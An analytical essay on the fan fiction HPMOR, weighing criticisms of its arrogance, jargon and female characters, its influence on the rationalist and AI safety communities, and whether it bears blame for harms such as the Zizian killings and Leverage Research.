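The belief in rare genius is harder to explain away, because admirers saw it too. In a warm 2012 review, Elharo says that Harry's intelligence is the story's real supernatural power, and that he begins the story wiser than 99% of people, real or magical. Rowling's Harry, by contrast, thinks like an eleven-year-old and grows up over seven books. su3su2u1 adds that intelligence is the only trait that counts in HPMOR, and that characters mainly use it to manipulate one another.

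The best reply is in the last chapter, where Harry decides that he beat someone older and smarter because he "had a reason to think", meaning people he wanted to protect. Yudkowsky's stated moral is therefore that caring matters more than cleverness, though most readers will have spent the previous 121 chapters enjoying the cleverness.

### Jargon, and trust in the author

In chapter 5, Harry explains the fundamental attribution error, people's habit of attributing behaviour to character when circumstances explain it better. The lesson is a good one for anyone inclined to look down on people they think foolish, but Harry introduces it by sighing that McGonagall won't have heard of it. su3su2u1 thought the explanation was decent but the sigh was a mistake, because it also directs Harry's exasperation at any reader who doesn't know the term. In chapter 4, Harry says he is doing a "Fermi calculation"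 when he could have said he was estimating how much gold was in the vault.

Technical names are useful because readers can look them up. They also show who belongs to the group. People who pick up a vocabulary at 16 may not notice how it sounds to others. The magazine Arc calls Yudkowsky's style "opaque and jargon-soaked" and says his writing never found a larger audience. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a readership that is probably in the hundreds of thousands.

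Yudkowsky told readers that the mysteries had solutions and that the text was full of clues, so a fan who found an apparent mistake had good reason to trust that he had planned it. After Hermione's death, one furious LessWrong user said that the story had lost him. Other users suggested ways Harry might bring her back, and the angry user soon wrote "Shame on me", adding that the story contained no red herrings. He was right that she would return. But someone who reads Yudkowsky's essays on AI with the same trust will explain away errors that ought to count against him.

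su3su2u1 saw a cost in money as well, and wanted to talk some of the story's commenters out of the "poor financial decision" of giving to MIRI. On the other side, fans contradicted Yudkowsky freely in the discussion threads, and LessWrong had its own warning on the subject before the first chapter appeared. Anthea's reading list includes Carl Shulman's March 2009 post *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*.

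### Hermione and the other women

Hermione's death in the summer of 2013 caused the angriest dispute. Readers called it "fridging", a term from comics for killing a woman mainly to give a male hero a motive. Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong that Rowling had assigned the roles and their sexes, and that if her Harry had been a girl, he would have written about Harriet. One reader proposed that a death is fridging if it mostly serves the hero's journey and isn't a fitting end to the woman's own. Yudkowsky preferred this to the definition he had looked up, but said he couldn't discuss whether it applied without giving away the plot.

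Several readers didn't accept that the roles had left him no choice. One pointed out that a writer who puts Superman in a situation where he has to kill has still chosen to write about Superman killing. Another thought Neville's death would have given Harry almost the same motive.

Yudkowsky answered at length in *A rant on HPMOR's anti-feminism or lack thereof*, a note on the HPMOR site. He wrote it after chapter 93, which was out by 6 July 2013, when daenerys (2013) invited comments on it in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 22*. A Tumblr user had complained at chapter 86 that McGonagall had less power to act than Snape, the potions teacher. Yudkowsky replied that he had always meant her to grow. Before he published chapter 1, he had written the words of her apology, in which she admits that she "did not believe in the virtues of Gryffindor itself". He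 couldn't say so until readers reached that scene, and he thought it unfair to attack an author who couldn't reply.

That is a good defence of McGonagall's story. It is weaker for Hermione, because she stayed dead for about twenty months for people following the serial, and one reader argued that what a story shows for most of its length matters at least as much as a revelation at the end. Yudkowsky had also changed much else in Rowling's world, including whom Harry's aunt married. He acknowledged that he could have made Hermione the young scientist and called the story "HGMOR", but said that wasn't the idea that had come to him.

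The society Hermione founds to promote female heroes shows the difficulty. su3su2u1 complains that Harry and Quirrell have to rescue its members, and that Harry and Dumbledore then discuss whether they should have let the girls fight bullies. By the end of the book Hermione is practically indestructible, but Harry will be sending her on quests. In the 2013 note, Yudkowsky said he included the society because Hermione would have founded it. In 2025 he told Gretta that it hadn't been in his outline, and that he added it so that her later arrest would make sense. Both explanations can be true, but the second helps the critics, since it means he added the most feminist part of the book to serve the plot.

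He also told Gretta that he had given Hermione every mark of a "Mary Sue", the fan fiction term for an implausibly perfect heroine. She beats Harry in class, returns from the dead and gets public credit for destroying Voldemort. He said nobody complains that she took over the story "because she didn't". His critics would agree that she didn't, but they consider that a fault.

su3su2u1 doesn't think any of this was intentional, since hardly anyone but Quirrell drives the plot. Nor is there much sign that the story drove women away. In the 2012 census, women made up a slightly larger share of those who had come through HPMOR than of respondents as a whole, though those answers date from before Hermione's death.

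### Death as an enemy

Harry's speeches against death in chapters 39 and 45 drew objections from readers who otherwise loved the book. In the LessWrong comments on chapter 39, some argued that hating death only makes life worse, since nobody can yet avoid it. They also argued that a sane person might one day decide they had lived enough, which Harry seems to rule out. Another commenter repeated Epicurus's argument that death can't be bad for the dead, since they experience nothing. Harry could reply that losing future good is bad whether or not anyone is there to feel the loss. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Dumbledore never presses Harry on it.

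Other critics treat the wish to defeat death as a kind of religion. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that Silicon Valley's dreams of space colonies, endless life and superintelligent AI amount to a promise of salvation through technology. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) traces the same dream to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who wrote about it long before HPMOR. The story therefore didn't originate the dream, though it may have passed it on to teenagers and made it more moving.

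This value gives people reasons for both caution and haste in developing AI. Someone who regards every death as a catastrophe has a strong reason to fear an AI that might kill everyone. They also have a reason to hurry, because a powerful AI might cure ageing, and about 60 million people die each year in the meantime.

### Does the plot condemn Harry's arrogance?

Defenders of the story often say that critics have mistaken Harry's faults for Yudkowsky's advice. By the end, Harry is so dangerous that Voldemort forces the vow on him, and the vow soon stops him from hastily revealing the secrets of magic to everyone.

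Alexander Wales, who wrote *The Metropolitan Man*, argued in his review of HPMOR that Harry never has a reason to change, and wins the climax by brutal killing instead of by overcoming his flaws. The largest change Wales found was that Harry starts out valuing truth and ends up supporting several conspiracies against the public. su3su2u1 similarly complained that Harry escapes the consequences of his actions. When McGonagall locks Harry's Time-Turner because he has misused it, he finds another student who will send messages back in time for a small fee. His enormous debt to Draco's father vanishes after two weeks, when Hermione dies.

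WSCFriedman answers Wales in the 2026 essay that likens the story to a Disney film about a serial killer. The essay defends the plot and barely discusses the community's culture. Wales thought the main plot began late, but Friedman sees a single plot from near the beginning, in which Harry's growth is tied to a conflict between worldviews. If Friedman is right, Quirrell's contempt for people is one side of that conflict, opposed by Harry's wish that even Voldemort should not suffer.

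Friedman's reading and Wales's complaint are compatible. Yudkowsky plainly rejects Quirrell's cynicism, and a reader who comes away despising humanity has misread the story. Yudkowsky is much gentler with Harry's confidence that he knows best. It repeatedly gets Harry into trouble, but he seldom suffers for it, and he has the Philosopher's Stone at the end.

### Did the story create this culture or attract it?

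Duncan's own essay gives a reason to doubt that the story created the culture. It describes the subculture as 25 years old, which puts its beginnings around 2001, nine years before the first chapter. The Sequences already contained much of the vocabulary and argued against accepting death. HPMOR also had little to do with some of the community's best-known customs. Duncan describes a secular winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, with nearly 500 people and a choir of 28. The ceremony, which resembles a church service much more than anything at Hogwarts, began in 2011, when Raymond Arnold invited nineteen friends to a New York apartment.

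Anthea and her guest Ernie Piper, a former technology journalist, are an informal control group. Both were clever children with internet access in semi-rural Alaska, and Piper admitted that he wanted to be the smartest person in the room. They wondered why they hadn't joined the rationalists. Piper said his attention span was too short for the long blog posts, and their co-host Jake thought that slightly different friends at school would have been enough to draw him in. If they are right, the taste for this culture is common and people end up in it by chance. Piper had never read HPMOR, though, so his case doesn't show how it would have affected him.

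At least one piece of the culture comes from the story. "Heroic responsibility" is Harry's phrase, and LessWrong now has an entry defining it. Someone could search the site's archive for phrases that first appeared in HPMOR and compare how quickly they spread with how quickly terms from the Sequences did. That would show which words the story supplied, but not whether the people using them had also adopted the attitudes behind them.

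A better test would follow individuals over time. Many LessWrong users mentioned when they first read HPMOR, and their earlier comments are still online, so a researcher could check whether they became more scornful of outsiders or institutions afterwards. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes most of the differences between readers and everyone else, but not the effect of joining the community at about the same time. To separate out that effect, the researcher would also need to study readers who never joined. If reading the story itself leads to contempt, those readers should show it too. If only the readers who joined LessWrong show it, they probably either learned it there or had it already.

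### What it means for AI safety

A narrow way into a field matters even if everyone who takes it is clever and sincere, because people who have read the same things tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of their agreement:

independent opinions = number of people ÷ (1 + (number of people − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between any two researchers' errors were 0.2, the average view of 100 researchers would be only about as reliable as that of five independent ones (100 ÷ 20.8), and 1,000 researchers would do hardly any better. The 0.2 is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure. But the example explains why it is fair to examine the origins of AI safety researchers, even though their origins can't show that any particular argument is wrong.

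Some of the field's early habits fit the story's outlook. MIRI looked for brilliant mathematicians who could solve alignment in a small private institute, and Yudkowsky had little faith that governments or universities would solve it. This could have led the field to neglect public policy and the ordinary engineering of safer products. HPMOR is hard to blame for this, though, because Yudkowsky had founded the institute on much the same principles ten years before he started writing the story. A group can also become more uniform for reasons unrelated to any book. Jake suggested on the podcast that once a community has enough "internet white guys", other people keep away.

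HPMOR also seems to have introduced too few people to the field to have set its assumptions. It was probably the first contact for only a few per cent of the people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, and Bostrom's and Singer's works ranked as highly as all of Yudkowsky's together. Gyges's claim that everyone else in AI safety is "a smokescreen" for Yudkowsky's circle doesn't fit people like Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook long before HPMOR existed. Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, came to fear AI after decades of building it.

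### The embarrassment of fan fiction

Journalists who want to make Yudkowsky look ridiculous can usually do so by citing HPMOR. The New Statesman (2025), discussing his warnings about AI, says that the story has 661,619 words and that Harry defeats Voldemort "with facts and logic". It then quotes Yudkowsky's description of *Project Lawful* as a "BDSM decision theory D&D fic". The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* calls HPMOR his "primary medium for recruiting people to his cause", which is an exaggeration, since even on LessWrong most people arrived by another route.

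The harm from this is difficult to estimate, because people who stop listening at the words "fan fiction" rarely say so. Gyges collects evidence that points the other way. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of his conversations with "leading AI experts", including Yudkowsky. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people in the industry don't take Yudkowsky's circle very seriously, blaming a "sex cult" and a "high horse", but in the same exchange called him one of the century's most powerful philosophers. Fan fiction wasn't among Roon's complaints. The story has also won over some respectable outsiders, including a writer at Law & Liberty, a site about law and political thought, who called it "absolutely marvelous".

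People who recommend HPMOR have disagreed about whether to apologise for it. One LessWrong user thought any introduction for newcomers should admit that fan fiction is "kind of weird and silly", explain how the story came about, and quote some well-read people who liked it. Another worried that humouring a prejudice strengthens it, and asked whether anyone would add such a disclaimer to *The Brothers Karamazov*. A third pointed out that HPMOR is almost twice as long as that novel.

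### The front-page debate

The same disagreement took a more practical form when two LessWrong users argued over whether the site should display HPMOR prominently on its front page. They soon agreed that established users didn't need to see it there, so the remaining question was whether newcomers should.

The supporter wanted to display HPMOR partly because it had changed the course of his life after several other books and people urging him to change the world had failed to. He thought the Sequences appealed to deliberate reasoning and the story to intuition and feeling. He also thought that displaying it would show that LessWrong didn't care much about conventional prestige, and that the visitors it put off would mostly be people who cared about the wrong things.

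His opponent thought some visitors would read the story and become more ambitious about improving the world, and others would enjoy it and stay. But the site would lose people who cared about prestige and might have learned to care less about it, along with open-minded people who don't like fan fiction. A few would laugh and tell their friends. He thought the losses outweighed the gains.

The supporter's argument about prestige is the weakest part of his case, and it bears on the charge that the entry route was too narrow. If a site introduces itself to visitors with a Harry Potter story, and its community is happy to lose those who find that embarrassing, it will fill up with people who are unusually comfortable looking odd. That helps a group with an unfashionable worry, as AI risk was in 2010, but hinders one that has to persuade civil servants, whose jobs require them to care about appearances.

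Both of them wanted better evidence. The opponent said he might change his mind if 10% of readers reported that the story had changed their lives, and the two discussed adding a question to the LessWrong survey. Another user's figures suggest that the survey would have missed most of the story's readers. That user had kept track of everyone who had read at least part of HPMOR on his recommendation, and counted 14 people including himself. Three were active in the community, and three more were interested in rationality but hadn't looked into it much. Six didn't seem to want to know more, and he had no information about the other two.

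## Is the story to blame for harm done in the community?

Some accounts connect HPMOR with harms much worse than arrogance. Several small groups at the edge of the rationalist community became abusive, and prosecutors accuse members of one group of murder. There is hardly any evidence that Harry's sense of responsibility led these people to extreme acts, though such a connection is conceivable. The story may have more to do with a less visible harm, the guilt of readers who think they ought to be saving the world and can't.

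### The Zizians

Outsiders call the associates of Jack LaSota, a blogger who writes as Ziz, "Zizians." WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as a group of very bright young computer scientists, apparently united by radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and animal rights. LaSota's lawyers reject the name and deny that she and her friends formed a cult, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

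The group came out of the rationalist community and then turned against it. The Nation (2025) reports that LaSota disagreed with many mainstream rationalist views and began encouraging her followers to confront the community. In 2019, five protesters in masks and black robes occupied the venue of a reunion for CFAR workshop alumni, and police turned the guests away. Mojave's *The Zizians*, a website warning people about the group, describes a helicopter and several police cars at the scene. Alexander Leatham had been a promising mathematics student, but Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) says that her life began to unravel after her arrest at the protest.

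News reports connect six deaths with the Zizians, including those of two members. In 2022, members allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, and ran a sword through him. Lind survived and shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. On the last night of that year, someone shot and killed Michelle Zajko's parents in their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, someone killed Lind, who was due to testify about the first attack. Days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont, and another agent killed Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group.

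Seven people were in jail in February 2026. This is the latest reported position in each case:

| Defendant | Main accusations | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; no trial date in June 2026 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind; murder of Borhanian | Trial repeatedly postponed; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
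| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents | Denied killing them before prosecutors charged her in June 2026 |
| Jack LaSota | Gun, drug and trespassing offences in Maryland; obstructing the investigation in Pennsylvania | Representing herself in a federal gun case |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing offences in Maryland | Charges pending in June 2026 |

Dao and Leatham face a murder charge over Borhanian's death, although Lind fired the shot. According to Courthouse News (2025), prosecutors argue that the attack made the pair responsible for her death.

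The Justice Department decided in August 2025 to seek the death penalty against Youngblut, according to Vermont Public's *Prosecutors seek death penalty against Zizians member* (2025). Almost a year later, her lawyer complained of receiving only limited evidence and asked the court to order that the evidence be preserved, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026).

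The Pennsylvania prosecutor says he is certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, though he doesn't know who was with her. He also admitted, "We don't have a smoking gun" (VTDigger, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, 2026). Zajko had denied the killings a year earlier in a 20-page open letter (WHYY, *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*). She later suggested in a court filing that her father might have shot her mother and then himself.

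LaSota is not charged with killing anyone. CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) reported in March that she was to undergo a mental competency assessment and wanted to represent herself. Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported on 12 November that she would do so in the federal gun case. No trial over any of the six deaths seems to have finished by then.

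### Leverage Research

The complaints about Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, concern psychological harm, not violence. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, August 2025) describes how Leverage's staff set out to explain the whole human mind with what they called Connection Theory. In "charting", they drew diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. In "belief reporting", a person firmly resolved to be honest and then said what they "really" believed. Belief reporting could do damage by itself, because someone briefly irritated with a partner might report that they didn't love them, and end the relationship.

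When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals, and they called these processes "demons". The term began as a metaphor, but many of them gradually took the occult literally. In some research groups, even deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around people's beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

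Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks from her own. Other research groups in the same organisation stayed fairly normal, especially those with a practical goal, such as one that helped start a cryptocurrency. Because each group kept its work secret from the others, the healthier groups couldn't restrain the less healthy ones.

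### Why such groups form

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with these and similar groups, and spoke to others who knew the community in its early years. Brennan is a rationalist with personal ties to some of the interviewees, who included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. The interviewees probably spoke more frankly than they would have to a stranger, but Brennan is not a neutral judge of the community.

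Brennan puts part of the blame on the Sequences, arguing that they implicitly promise that anyone who learns to think properly can become brilliant and happy and help decide humanity's future. That promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or close to homeless, and many were transgender people whose families had cut them off. They had more to gain from joining a group that offered help, and were less able to leave if it mistreated them.

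Isolation made matters worse. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and mail handling, so they had few outsiders to ask whether something was normal. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, pointed out that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts may still hand their thinking over to someone else, "but not to the typical authorities".

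The belief that AI may soon kill everyone adds urgency. Someone who believes this but lacks the skills to work on AI safety may join any project that seems to help, or spend endless hours trying to fix their own flaws. The belief can also make people feel enormously important. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians called it "a story in which they matter", and thought it made a gunfight and an argument about the dishes seem about equally serious.

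Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves were the main cause of the harm, whereas academics who study such groups often treat beliefs as excuses for control by a leader. Brennan likewise attributes the Zizians' violence to their beliefs, specifically an unusual version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. But Brennan also says that the group has no former members and that anything about its inner workings is speculation. The evidence for this confident explanation is therefore mostly what members wrote and what their former friends remember.

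The same ideals helped other people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed in the morning by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. A member of Black Lotus, an abusive group that ran a camp at the Burning Man festival, had been stuck in a dead-end job until the group's leader put him in charge of building the camp. He found that he could manage a dozen people, and he still values that.

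Brennan thinks the difference was largely in how people spent their days. Members of the worst groups talked for hours about one another's motives, once about what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip, while people in Benton House learned to drive and got jobs.

### From heroic responsibility to violence

Brennan's long article mentions HPMOR in only one sentence, which says that early rationalist writing, including the story and the Sequences, emphasised "the lone hero, standing defiantly against an uncaring world". An argument against the story could begin there. Harry teaches readers that they must see a problem solved, not just do their part. On LessWrong they learn that AI could destroy humanity, which makes this the problem to solve. Almost any crime looks small beside human extinction. A reader who becomes convinced that violence is necessary would then feel obliged to use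 it.

The first part of this argument is believable. Blume's way of getting out of bed resembles heroic responsibility, whether or not he got it from the story, and the idea is well known on LessWrong.

The link between responsibility and crime is much weaker. In the passage that LessWrong quotes to explain the idea, Harry tells Hermione that "Following the school rules isn't an excuse". He means that following the rules doesn't excuse failure, not that any rule may be broken. A surgeon can feel wholly responsible for saving a patient without thinking it acceptable to steal a kidney. If anything, someone who can't blame others for the outcome has more reason to make sure they are right before breaking the rules.

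The plot makes this distinction harder to see, because Harry breaks the law and kills people, and things turn out well. But the story also contains a warning that fits Brennan's account. Harry helps a murderer escape from Azkaban because Quirrell, the cleverest and most charming adult he knows, has deceived him about her. A reader who takes that episode seriously should be more suspicious of brilliant mentors who ask for something terrible in a good cause.

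The argument fits the alleged crimes worst of all. The victims were a landlord who was going to testify, a couple estranged from their daughter, and an agent making a traffic stop. None of them is known to have had anything to do with AI, and killing them could not have made AI safer. If Brennan is right about the decision theory, the Zizians were responding to what they saw as threats to themselves.

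That theory seems to derive from functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at MIRI and which is the first topic in Mojave's account of the group's philosophy. Under functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were setting a policy that others can predict. Someone who never gives in to blackmail may receive fewer threats, so refusing can be worthwhile even when it hurts. "Always escalate" doesn't follow from this. Suppose giving in to a threat does a person one unit of harm and fighting does 50. A policy of fighting then reduces the total harm only if it prevents more than 49 out of every 50 threats. An officer who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so the policy would prevent almost none of those encounters.

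Yudkowsky's technical work, badly distorted, may therefore have had some influence on the group, but blaming his novel is a separate claim.

### Did they cite the story?

The defendants' reported statements are about things other than HPMOR. Leatham told a court that her prosecution was "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people". Zajko has accused the police of lying and the government of framing Youngblut. Besides decision theory, Mojave's account of the group's philosophy covers three ideas that don't come from HPMOR: moral progress, the two hemispheres of the brain, and Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it.

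LaSota may well have mentioned the story in her blog, as many rationalists did in those years, but a mention would show influence only if she gave the story as a reason for doing something. The public still knows very little about motives, and even the prosecutor who charged Zajko said it was difficult to say what had led to the killings. More evidence may come out at the trials, and it could change this assessment.

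The charge doesn't fit the other groups any better. Leverage had its own psychological theories. Black Lotus borrowed from fiction, but from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Its members used the game's ideas to practise ignoring social norms, and the leader gained power over them because he supposedly understood those ideas best. This shows that a group can misuse fiction that isn't about rationality.

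Snyder's case is better evidence that writing can be dangerous. According to Brennan, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest apart from reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, and the blog persuaded him to, then writing alone was enough to lead someone to kill. But a blog that openly recommends escalation is a far more direct influence than a novel whose hero decides that even Voldemort should not suffer pointlessly.

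### Other readers and other movements

If the story made people violent, we would expect more violence among its readers than we see. Suppose 200,000 people have read much of it. At roughly the American murder rate of five a year per 100,000 people, a random group of that size would commit about ten murders a year. Fans of long stories about reasoning are presumably much less violent than average, but even at a twentieth of that rate, they would commit about five murders in ten years. Prosecutors accuse Zizians of killing four people themselves, and it isn't clear that all the accused had read HPMOR.

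The figures look worse for the community. If it has 20,000 members, which is a guess, the same low rate gives an expected half a murder in ten years, so four would be far too many. But the four killings all involve one small group, so they are more like one unlucky event than four independent ones. A single group is weak evidence about the community, and even weaker evidence about a book that most of its readers never discussed with a rationalist.

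Similar groups have formed without any such novel. Synanon began in California in 1958 as a programme for drug addicts, held marathon sessions in which members attacked one another's faults, and turned violent in the 1970s. The Weather Underground grew out of American student politics, and three of its members died in 1970 when a bomb they were making exploded. Ayn Rand's circle, which critics called a cult, did have novels at its centre, but nobody died. Isolation, a great cause and a demanding inner circle seem to matter much more than fiction.

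The heroic plot is also common outside HPMOR. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained on the EA Forum that fantasy heroes constantly endanger a city or a planet to save one person they can't bear to lose. He wants people to condemn this and worries that it has more influence than they think. If he is right, many superhero films share the blame, and they have much larger audiences than Yudkowsky does.

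The case for blaming HPMOR is stronger when the harm is burnout and guilt. Harry puts no limit on what a person should take on, and Blume, who thrived on that kind of motivation, said nobody can live that way forever. Someone who can't do AI research but believes there are no excuses could easily be miserable for years without joining a group or harming anyone else. Brennan describes such people but doesn't say how many there are or whether they had read the story.

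### What the community did about it

Rationalists had noticed the danger before the shootings of 2025. Read's *The Zizians and the Rationalist death* mentions several websites and posts warning about LaSota's influence. Mojave's site describes how the group cut people off from their friends and encouraged them to deprive themselves of sleep, supposedly by resting one half of the brain at a time.

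Such warnings can also backfire. According to Brennan, people from Leverage had to defend or apologise for their work at parties, so they went to fewer and lost touch with the wider rationalist community. Brennan therefore advises people to stay friends with someone in a worrying group and talk to them about ordinary things.

The community's changes are harder to establish. CFAR used to blur the line between developing its courses, managing its staff and giving them therapy. It now tests most new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and Brennan says it has tried to drop techniques that don't leave people better off. This is a sensible precaution, though CFAR was never as extreme as Leverage. Yudkowsky has mostly kept out of running the community's houses and organisations, and Brennan gives him credit for discouraging isolation and surrounding himself with people who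 disagree with him.

One interviewee doubted that there was a special problem to solve, saying that abuse and even murder happen everywhere and rationalists just do it in a more interesting way. Brennan takes this possibility seriously but still recommends that people keep friends outside the community and keep their job, housing and therapy separate. Brennan also recommends telling newcomers honestly how unlikely they are to get a job in AI safety, and not treating their lives as pointless if they don't get one.

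Brennan also wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person shouldn't do even when they have a really good argument for them. Yudkowsky wrote about these in the Sequences in 2008, so a reader who went on from HPMOR to his essays could have found the idea there.
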